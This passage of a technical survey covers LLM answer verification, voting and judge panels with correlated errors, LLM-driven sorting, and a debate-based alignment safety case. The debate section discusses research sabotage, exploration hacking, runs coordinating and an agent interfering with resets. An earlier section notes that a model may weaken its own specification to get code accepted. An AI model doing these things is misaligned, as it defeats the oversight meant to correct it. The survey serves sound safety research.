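Checking each answer several times may not lower f either. In the data Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the same change lowered that share by a quarter.

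### One-sided verification

Where no reliable verifier exists, as for most new research proofs, a person can make the final decision. The automatic verifier then only has to save that person time without discarding valid work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) aim to reject as many invalid answers as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones. Human experts review whatever passes.

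If a share p of the candidates is valid, the number of candidates that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid candidates that the verifier rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of valid ones that it rejects. On a set of university competition problems, a standard voting method had a TNR of 38.4%, and OSVerify, Nie and colleagues' method, had a TNR of 70.4%. If 1% of candidates are valid and the FNR is 5%, experts read about 65 accepted candidates for each valid one with the voting method and about 32 with OSVerify.

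OSVerify separates finding possible errors from judging them. One LLM checks the whole solution, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists everything that might be wrong. Another votes, over repeated calls, on whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if at least one suspected error gets enough votes. Judging a specific objection proved easier for the LLM than judging a whole solution.

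With rejections of valid solutions held to 5%, OSVerify left people an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did across three sets of problems. Further training of the model that judges errors increased the reduction to 57%. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used to report the results, so the 5% rate may not hold on new problems. In a practical trial, OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

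None of this makes an accepted answer more certain than the expert's judgement. The resampling ceiling still applies, with f now the chance that a wrong answer passes both the program and the expert.

### Sound verifiers and the specification gap

A sound verifier accepts only answers that meet the specification, so f = 0 and the ceiling is 100% for every task the model can solve at all. Accepted answers meet the specification even if the model is incompetent or malicious. Proof assistants such as Lean and program verifiers such as Dafny come close to this ideal, though either may contain bugs. A sound verifier may reject some correct answers, but this only makes the loop take longer.

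Some verifiers are sound only within limits. ESBMC, the tool Dantas and colleagues designed their pipeline around, can check a program's behaviour up to a chosen number of loop iterations. Acceptance then means that no violation occurs within that number, and covering longer runs requires a further proof step.

Even a sound verifier proves only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may not express what the user wanted. A specification usually consists of preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which state what must be true of the output. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that any program passes if no input can satisfy the precondition or if the postcondition is always true.

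Less extreme cases are harder to notice. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters alone. An LLM wrote a specification for it, and the verifier accepted the program. But the specification covered only lowercase input and required only that the output be some capital letter. A program that turned every "b" into "Q" would also have met it.

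Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how common such gaps are. They rebuilt an earlier system for writing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether the output was correct. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. A postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the share with a meaningful one could be higher, but it can't exceed 5.3%.

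Even when every program has a specification, a verified program may not do what the user wanted. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each program to refer to a separate specification, which an LLM also writes. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from errors in the tests or in translating the programs to another language. But measured against what the user wanted, the sound verifier had false positives, so the resampling ceiling applies again, because extra attempts can't remove an error that the specification permits.

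A tester can check the specification itself by giving it inputs paired with wrong outputs and confirming that it rejects them. For example, a weak specification for a function that should return the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least zero. It would accept 0 as the output for the list 5, 3, 7, so testing it with that pair would reveal the fault. Such tests cover only the pairs that someone thought to include, so they improve confidence in the specification without proving it right.

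A person can also read the specification, which is often much shorter than the program. This works only if the specification is fixed before the loop starts. If the model is allowed to rewrite it after a failed attempt, weakening the postcondition can be the easiest way to get the program accepted, and the proof will still be valid.

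## When do many imperfect answers add up to a reliable one?

Many tasks have no verifier, or only one that accepts some wrong answers. A program can still sample several answers to the same question and take the most common one. According to the usual proofs, the chance of a wrong result then falls exponentially as the number of answers grows. These proofs assume that the answers are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one on every question.

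### A million steps by vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* introduced MAKER, the most ambitious use of such a proof, in November 2025. The system is meant to keep small error rates from ruining long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000.

MAKER uses separate model calls for each step, with prompts that contain only the instructions and the current state of the task. For each step, the program samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format before counting votes, because these faults often accompany mistakes in reasoning.

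The success formula treats the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Let p be the chance that a vote is right and q = 1 − p the chance that it is wrong. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped version k fewer, so the original is (p/q)^k times as likely. This is true of every such pair of sequences, so the right answer is (p/q)^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, which gives

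P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^k)

P(all s steps correct) = (1 + (q/p)^k)^(−s)

At p = 0.99, p/q is 99. With k = 3, about one step in 970,000 goes wrong, so a task of a million steps succeeds about 36% of the time. Raising k to 4 reduces the errors to about one step in 96 million, and the task then succeeds 99% of the time.

Raising k by one thus lets the system handle about 99 times as many steps at the same reliability, so the necessary k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Weaker models need a larger lead. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, k must be 4 at p = 0.99, 8 at p = 0.9 and 42 at p = 0.6. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), or roughly 4, 10 and 210 in these cases.

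The formula also explains why MAKER divides the task so finely. If each call carried out m steps, its vote would be right only if all m steps were, and the expected cost would rise by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### The Towers of Hanoi run

MAKER's designers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg in between. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The prompt described a strategy that determines every move, so the model only had to apply it and write down the new position. Using GPT-4.1-mini (a small model) and k = 3, MAKER made every move correctly.

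The run is good evidence that voting can keep a very long task on track when the steps are easy and similar. The designers acknowledge that an ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. Such a program could also have checked each move. Voting is more useful for tasks that have no such check, but then someone must find a way to divide the task, and it is harder to measure how often the model gets a step right. In a small experiment on multiplication, the designers used model calls to divide each problem and to vote on the divisions. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

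The formula assumes the same p for every step, which was false in the Hanoi run. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with one in a thousand for shorter ones. With a uniform error rate and independent votes, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers removed some of the double errors, but not all.

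Step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In the published wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it tried to put disk 13 on top of disk 2. The wrong votes were split between two answers that made this illegal move but recorded different positions afterwards. If the program had counted votes for the move alone, the vote would have been closer.

Voting fails on a step where the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10, so a larger k makes the mistake more likely. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being like this, a task of a million steps has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63% chance of containing at least one such step. The whole run therefore fails about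 63% of the time, however large k is.

Such steps are hard to rule out in advance. Before the full run, the designers sampled two answers for each of 10,000 random steps. They found no step where both were wrong and took this as a sign that the errors were independent enough. But if the model always failed on one step in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain no such step 37% of the time, and a task of a million steps would contain about 100 of them. The designers suggest rewording the prompt between votes. That could help when a particular wording misleads the model, but not when the model is wrong about the subject.

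### Why independent attempts fail together

As in the earlier example of three calls and a vote, separate calls can be independent on each question and still fail on the same questions. If θ is the model's chance of error on a question, the chance that two calls are both wrong, averaged over all questions, is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every question is equally hard for the model. Otherwise, double errors are more common than you would predict from the average error rate alone.

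Engineers ran into this problem with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the finished versions vote on each output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs.

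Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, far more than independent failures could explain. This happened because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they had copied from one another. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may add much less reliability than the independence assumption predicts, though they did not conclude that it is pointless.

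### How many votes is a panel worth?

A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of votes. If the errors of N answers have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of those answers is as noisy as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The result is N when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. However many answers there are, it never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, nine answers are worth 2.1 votes and a million are worth 2.5.

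The source of the correlation is clearest in numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so that an estimate ten times too high could cancel one ten times too low.

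A model's answers to any given question varied almost independently around their average. But that average was usually wrong, and differences in its error from question to question accounted for about 91% of the variation in error. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The independence assumption was nearly true here, and averaging failed because the answers were biased.

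After the models exchanged estimates and revised their own over two rounds, the spread of the estimates had fallen by 93%, but their shared error was practically unchanged. The growing agreement was therefore not a sign of accuracy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. One of its panels had ten judges, formed from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. Another consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

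| Answers combined | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Fermi estimates from one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 Fermi estimates from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 9 models comparing sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges based on small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 judges from leading companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

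If the nine models on Kohli's panel had made errors independently, their combined vote would have been about 94% accurate. It was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independence would have implied 99.99%. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too, but adjusting for human disagreement on each question explained only 7% of the gap.

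*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a similar result for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model and about 75% for the average model. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best and has no questions with known answers to test them on. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but nothing in the votes showed which model to believe.

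The three leading judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though each judge was right at least 91% of the time and they came from different companies. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong key. Suppose two judges err independently, each on 5% of questions, and 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. Each judge will then appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time, and both at once about 3% of the time, so their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that errors in the key had little effect on the results for the ten weaker judges, but the effect would be larger for judges who make few errors of their own.

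Correlation also distorts statistical tests. Ten judges who each vote on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of random sets of 100 questions and tested on each whether the judges significantly preferred the better responses. On one type of question, the result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote separately, and in only 52% when they counted each question once. (The same mistake is possible wherever several judges score an AI debate.)

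### Choosing models that fail differently

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that for yes/no questions, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models if their errors were independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model that makes different mistakes may be a better addition than a more accurate one.

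They also prove that correlation sets a floor under the error rate of the panel, even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers. In their model, each question has a difficulty that affects every model alike, and each model adds some random variation of its own. If every model has the error rate ε, and ρ now stands for the correlation between these hidden scores, the floor is

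Φ(Φ^(−1)(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. With ε = 20%, the floor is 11.7% at ρ = 0.5 and 4.6% at ρ = 0.25. It is simply the share of questions so hard that each model is more likely to be wrong than right. On those questions more votes make the wrong answer more certain, exactly as in MAKER. (The correlation between the errors themselves is lower than ρ, so the correlations in the table can't go straight into this formula.)

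Choosing models from different companies or families is a common way to look for diversity, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. For error rates p₁ and p₂ with correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping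 the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 17% would reduce them to 8.0%.

Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from different companies had only 1.4 effective votes but scored 93.3%. That difference in accuracy is about seven questions out of 400, so it could be chance. Still, the number of effective votes doesn't measure accuracy, since a panel of people guessing at random would have the maximum number.

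A designer can also look for diversity in how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs with a standard file-compression method. Texts with similar patterns compress better together, so the space saved measures how alike two models' writing is, beyond what length and choice of characters would explain. Pairs of models that wrote less alike were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated families of tests.

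Tieman and Markou selected panels of five models for this kind of diversity, and these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels without it. They counted a question as unanswered unless at least three models agreed. The method is easy to try because it needs no questions with known answers. But a tenth fewer wrong answers would lower a 10% error rate only to 9%. If the five models each had a 10% error rate and their errors were independent, a majority vote would lower it to 0.9%.

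### Sorting with a model's comparisons

Voting combines several answers to one question, while sorting combines answers to many different questions. In *Verbalized Algorithms*, Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model only for small decisions inside a classical algorithm. To sort thousands of customer complaints by urgency, for example, a standard sorting program chooses which pairs to compare, and the model picks the more urgent complaint in each pair. If the model's choices are correct, the program's proven properties still hold, such as sorting n items correctly in about n log n comparisons.

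Algorithms that are equally correct with perfect comparisons can differ greatly in reliability when some comparisons are wrong. Suppose a program looks for the largest of 1,000 numbers and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of error. One method goes through the list, keeping the larger number each time. It finds the maximum only about 10% of the time, because the maximum must win a comparison with every number after it, about 500 on average. A knockout tournament also makes 999 comparisons, but the maximum has to win at most ten of them, so the tournament finds it at least 90% of the time.

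Lall and colleagues found the same advantage in practice. On lists of 1,000 integers, a tournament was the only method they tried that reliably found the maximum or came very close to it. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers also reduced this bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the model's probabilities.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. If a model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, no ranking is consistent with all three answers. Ordinary sorting proofs assume that such cycles never occur. When they do, an item's position can depend on which pairs the algorithm compares.

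In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in decisions where a cycle could do real harm. Three small models decided which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should treat first. For each set of 30 cases, the models compared all 435 pairs. If a judge tossed a coin for every pair, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle, while a perfectly consistent judge would produce none. A random group of 30 gives an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate among hundreds of cases, so the test needs relatively few comparisons.

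They also measured whether a model's rankings stayed the same when they repeated the procedure with a new selection of pairs. On all four datasets, Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles but Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings, even though Qwen had the most cycles on three of them. Pokharel and colleagues point out that neither test can detect a bias that the model applies consistently, so a model can pass both and still be wrong.

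Some algorithms are designed to tolerate cycles. In *BlitzRank*, Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026) use a model to rank documents by relevance to a search query. Their program shows the model 10 or 20 documents at a time and infers further preferences from the results. If A beats B and B beats C, it doesn't need to compare A with C. It puts documents in a cycle in the same tier. They prove that the program always finishes and returns a set of top documents that is correct according to the fixed preferences they assume the model has for every pair.

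With GPT-4.1 and 100 documents per query, BlitzRank ended with an average of 94 tiers when it compared 10 documents at a time and 85 when it compared 20. Cycles were therefore uncommon, but more frequent when the model judged more documents at once. The documents in a cycle also tended to have similar scores on a standard measure of word overlap with the query, which suggests that most cycles occur among documents that are about equally relevant. BlitzRank ranked documents about as accurately as a method that compares them two at a time, and used about a seventh as many tokens. Using fewer tokens is the main benefit of the proof, since methods without a proof ranked the documents about equally well.

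Random errors are a greater threat to this design than to a simple vote. If a model ranks 100 documents consistently, except that it once prefers the worst to the best, every document becomes part of a cycle and all 100 end up in one tier. Agrawal and colleagues saw no sign of such collapses in their experiments, but they say that finding a proof that allows for random errors is an open problem.

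KwickSort, one of the algorithms that Lall and colleagues use, has a weaker guarantee that still applies when the model's preferences contain cycles. It picks a random item, puts everything the model prefers to that item on one side and everything else on the other, and repeats the process on each side. On average, the final order contradicts at most three times as many of the model's preferences as the best possible order would. If a model asked to rank essays by quality always prefers the longer one, its preferences contain no cycles, and the best possible order contradicts none of them. The guarantee then means that KwickSort will rank the essays by length.

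A guarantee about the true order also requires a limit on the number of wrong comparisons. Suppose the model's preferences are wrong for D pairs. The true order contradicts D of its preferences, so the order that contradicts the fewest contradicts at most D, and KwickSort's order contradicts at most 3D on average. KwickSort's order therefore differs from the true one on at most 4D pairs on average. With 100 items, there are 4,950 pairs. If the model is wrong about 5% of them, the bound allows an average of 990 pairs in the wrong order, or a fifth of the total.

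## What does a safety case based on debate assume of its models and judges?

Voting fails when most of the answers are wrong in the same way, and for many questions no program can check the answer. A person could decide instead, but the answer may be too complex for anyone to judge unaided. In an AI debate, two models argue over the answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. If false claims are easier to attack than true ones, the models should learn to argue honestly.

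*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sets out how a developer could argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe to use. The argument needs oracle assumptions about both the models, which must have learned to debate well, and the judges.

### The first debate theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

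One example is counting primes. Suppose an agent claims to know how many primes there are below a million. It must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, so an opponent that knows the true counts can pick a half with a wrong count. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 halvings only one number is left. The judge can easily test whether that number is prime, without having to count anything.

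In the debate theorem, the judge can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one adviser, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers have a short proof.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only". They consider it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they worry that human judges may just keep their existing beliefs.

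### Prover-estimator debate

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and a debater claims that x is itself prime. It divides the numbers below x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that x is not prime, so the opponent knows that the argument is wrong somewhere. But to say where, it would have to factor x, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. This is called an obfuscated argument. Such arguments have also come up unplanned in experiments.

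*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check, which is a heavy burden on a large task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debates short and change what the opponent has to do. Their protocol, first published in 2025, works like this:

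1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if the two tend to agree.
2. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover bets that the estimator's earlier probability for the claim was too high or too low, given the new ones. It wins or loses in proportion to the gap.
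4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, and the verdict settles the prover's last bet.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can assign a 90% probability to each subclaim and 0% to the whole claim. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. Under the old rules, the opponent would have had to name the false subclaim and would have failed nine times out of ten.

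But an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting many subclaims. The theorem therefore requires the honest prover's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × e whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would overturn that majority. In the worst case, whenever any favourable studies are wrong, exactly a quarter of them are, so the conclusion is wrong four times as often as each favourable study and ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error overturns the majority and ρ = 50. A deduction from ten premises, all of which it needs, has ρ = 10.

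The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the prover divides a claim. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose arguments are stable, can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that can hold the prover's average payoff to

P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where the margin η shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover can therefore earn the honest payoff only by being right nearly all the time. The result for training concerns an approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it nearly as well as possible. There, the prover is right with probability above 1 − 5δ, where δ depends on how closely the conditions hold.

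These assumptions have to hold very closely. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest payoff is 1/4,096, on a scale from −1 to 1. For an error rate of 0.001, δ is 0.0002, and each model's payoff must be within 0.0002/4,096, or about 0.00000005, of the best it could get. Stability and the prover's ability to answer every subclaim may each fail on at most one question in 20 million. The limit on the estimator's size, counted in steps that may each consult the prover, is proportional to 1/η², which is over 400 trillion here. This limit also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per division. These are worst-case bounds, and trained models may do far better, but someone would have to measure that.

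Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that three of them found and fixed the error. The proof treats human judgement as an oracle that is right by definition, so the bound has no term for a judge's mistakes.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since found a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The second debater either wins by showing that the first debater's argument is too unstable, or picks a subclaim at random, with suitable probabilities, to debate further. The guarantee now covers each question separately instead of the average question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Each debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so catching a lie 99% of the time could take about 4,700 debates. They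 also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

### The four claims of the safety case

The safety case concerns an AI agent that does research for the company that built it, inside an offline datacentre. Each run lasts perhaps 12 hours and produces something like a research paper, after which staff reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The company uses debate to evaluate everything the agent does, continues training it during deployment, and uses a paper only if it passes several further debates.

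Buhl and colleagues divide the argument into four key claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. The second is that at such an equilibrium the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment. The fourth is that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. They diagram the argument with a box for each piece of evidence and leave the box blank where they have none.

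| Key claim | What a developer must show | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equilibrium | Models with realistic computing power can reach one | Proof |
| | Training has settled | Observation: diminishing returns, plausible outputs |
| | Training can find a global equilibrium in realistic time | "Weak evidence" from simpler games |
| | Exploration hacking is the main thing that could prevent this | Blank box |
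| | The models are not exploration hacking | Guarantees that nobody yet knows how to obtain |
| 2. Error rate at most ε′ | Debate gives nearly the same answers as checking every possible argument | Proof |
| | Checking every argument would lead to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| | Human judges' systematic errors are bounded | Experiment: trial debates |
| | The AI that imitates the judges is accurate | Tests of its ability to scheme |
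| | Small deviations don't change the answers (stability) | Blank box |
| 3. Rate stays below ε | Continued training corrects any drift | Evidence that the training is set up properly |
| 4. Rate is tolerable | Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Threat modelling |
| | The agent can't take that many in one run | Calculation |

In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might never use a certain good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues admit that their focus on this danger is "mostly a hunch", and they call the lack of guarantees against it a major gap.

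Prover-estimator debate is meant to supply the two proofs, but a proof that good strategies exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of debate theory in general. In its model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides by observing its verdicts. The paper constructs problems that opposed debaters can't learn at all, although cooperating debaters can learn them after only a constant number of mistakes.

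Continued training can correct an agent whose behaviour drifts, but it uses the same kind of judge as the original training, so it can't correct an error that the judges reward. Even when everything works, the sketch's bound on total loss over T steps includes a term proportional to ε′ × T, so the loss can keep growing at a steady rate, as it could for RAFA with an imperfect model.

### Which errors wash out?

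Buhl and colleagues require a bound only on judges' systematic errors, because they expect that random errors "should wash out over the course of training", much as noise in gradients averages out while bias does not. A judge who picks the wrong winner at random 10% of the time still favours honesty on balance. But if a judge is always wrong about one statistical method, the models learn the same error.

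Debaters also influence which questions reach the judge. A judge who errs on 1% of randomly chosen questions may err far more often on the questions a trained debater steers towards. Trial debates with untrained debaters would not reveal this higher error rate.

In the safety case, an AI that imitates human judges decides the debates. Asking it several times may not remove even the errors that look random. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors when the same model votes repeatedly, and found that it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark. By the formula for effective votes, nine votes from such a judge are equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent votes.

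Rare judging errors can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that there are problems where a learner with a perfect judge makes only d mistakes, but k misjudged rounds force at least on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, k corrupted rounds add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. With d = 10 and 1% of rounds misjudged, a debate learner could therefore be wrong about 10% of the time, ignoring constant factors. The proof allows the misjudged rounds to be the worst possible ones, so it doesn't refute the claim that truly random errors cancel out, but it does show that a low error rate is not enough by itself.

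Buhl and colleagues leave open how low the systematic error must be, but the definition of stability gives a worst-case answer. If each of the judge's final verdicts is wrong with probability at most b, the claims one level up are wrong with probability at most ρb, those above them with probability at most ρ²b, and so on. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the bound grows by a factor of 1,024. Keeping the probability of error at the top below 0.001 would then require a judge whose probability of error on any given final question is less than one in a million.

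The worst case arises only if the judge's errors coincide. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a claim, and the judge is wrong about each study 5% of the time. Independent errors would overturn the majority less than once in a million times, but errors that always affect 17 supporting studies at once would overturn it about 19% of the time.

### A hundred errors

The fourth claim has the same difficulty. If ε = 0.001 and the agent makes 100,000 decisions, it makes 100 errors on average. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as a deliberate bad action, and they let Z be the number of bad actions that sabotage requires. Suppose the agent makes the 100,000 decisions in 100 separate runs of 1,000 each, and that a run ends in disaster if it contains at least Z errors.

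| How the errors fall | Z = 5 | Z = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 31% chance of at least one disaster | About 1 chance in 90,000 |
| Concentrated to do the most harm | 20 disasters | 10 disasters |

The average error rate is 0.001 in every cell. Raising Z from 5 to 10 makes scattered errors almost harmless but only halves the number of disasters from coordinated errors. Without an assumption about how the errors are distributed, the error rate implies only that there are at most 100/Z disasters on average. To keep that average below 0.01 when Z = 10, the agent could make no more than 0.1 errors on average in 100,000 decisions, an error rate of one in a million.

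The sketch's calculation therefore depends on keeping the runs isolated, which is why the datacentre is reset. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because the same underlying system acts in all of them. This coordination need not be deliberate. If an agent has learned to misread one kind of experiment because the judges always accepted the misreading, it will repeat the misreading in every run where such an experiment comes up.

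The same is true of the final check on each paper. If a sabotaged paper exploits something the judge always gets wrong, it will pass every repeated debate.

Z, the number of bad actions the agent needs to cause harm, is also uncertain, because continued training may make the agent more capable and so able to cause harm with fewer. The argument fails if one bad action is enough, so Buhl and colleagues restrict it to low-stakes settings.

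### How well do people judge debates?

Two studies from October 2026 are relevant to the premise that human judges make only bounded systematic errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway a judge in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one language model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases, by repeating early information, adding length, using fallacies or using jargon. This gave 68 debates, including an unmanipulated one for each story. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the original story, and chose a suspect.

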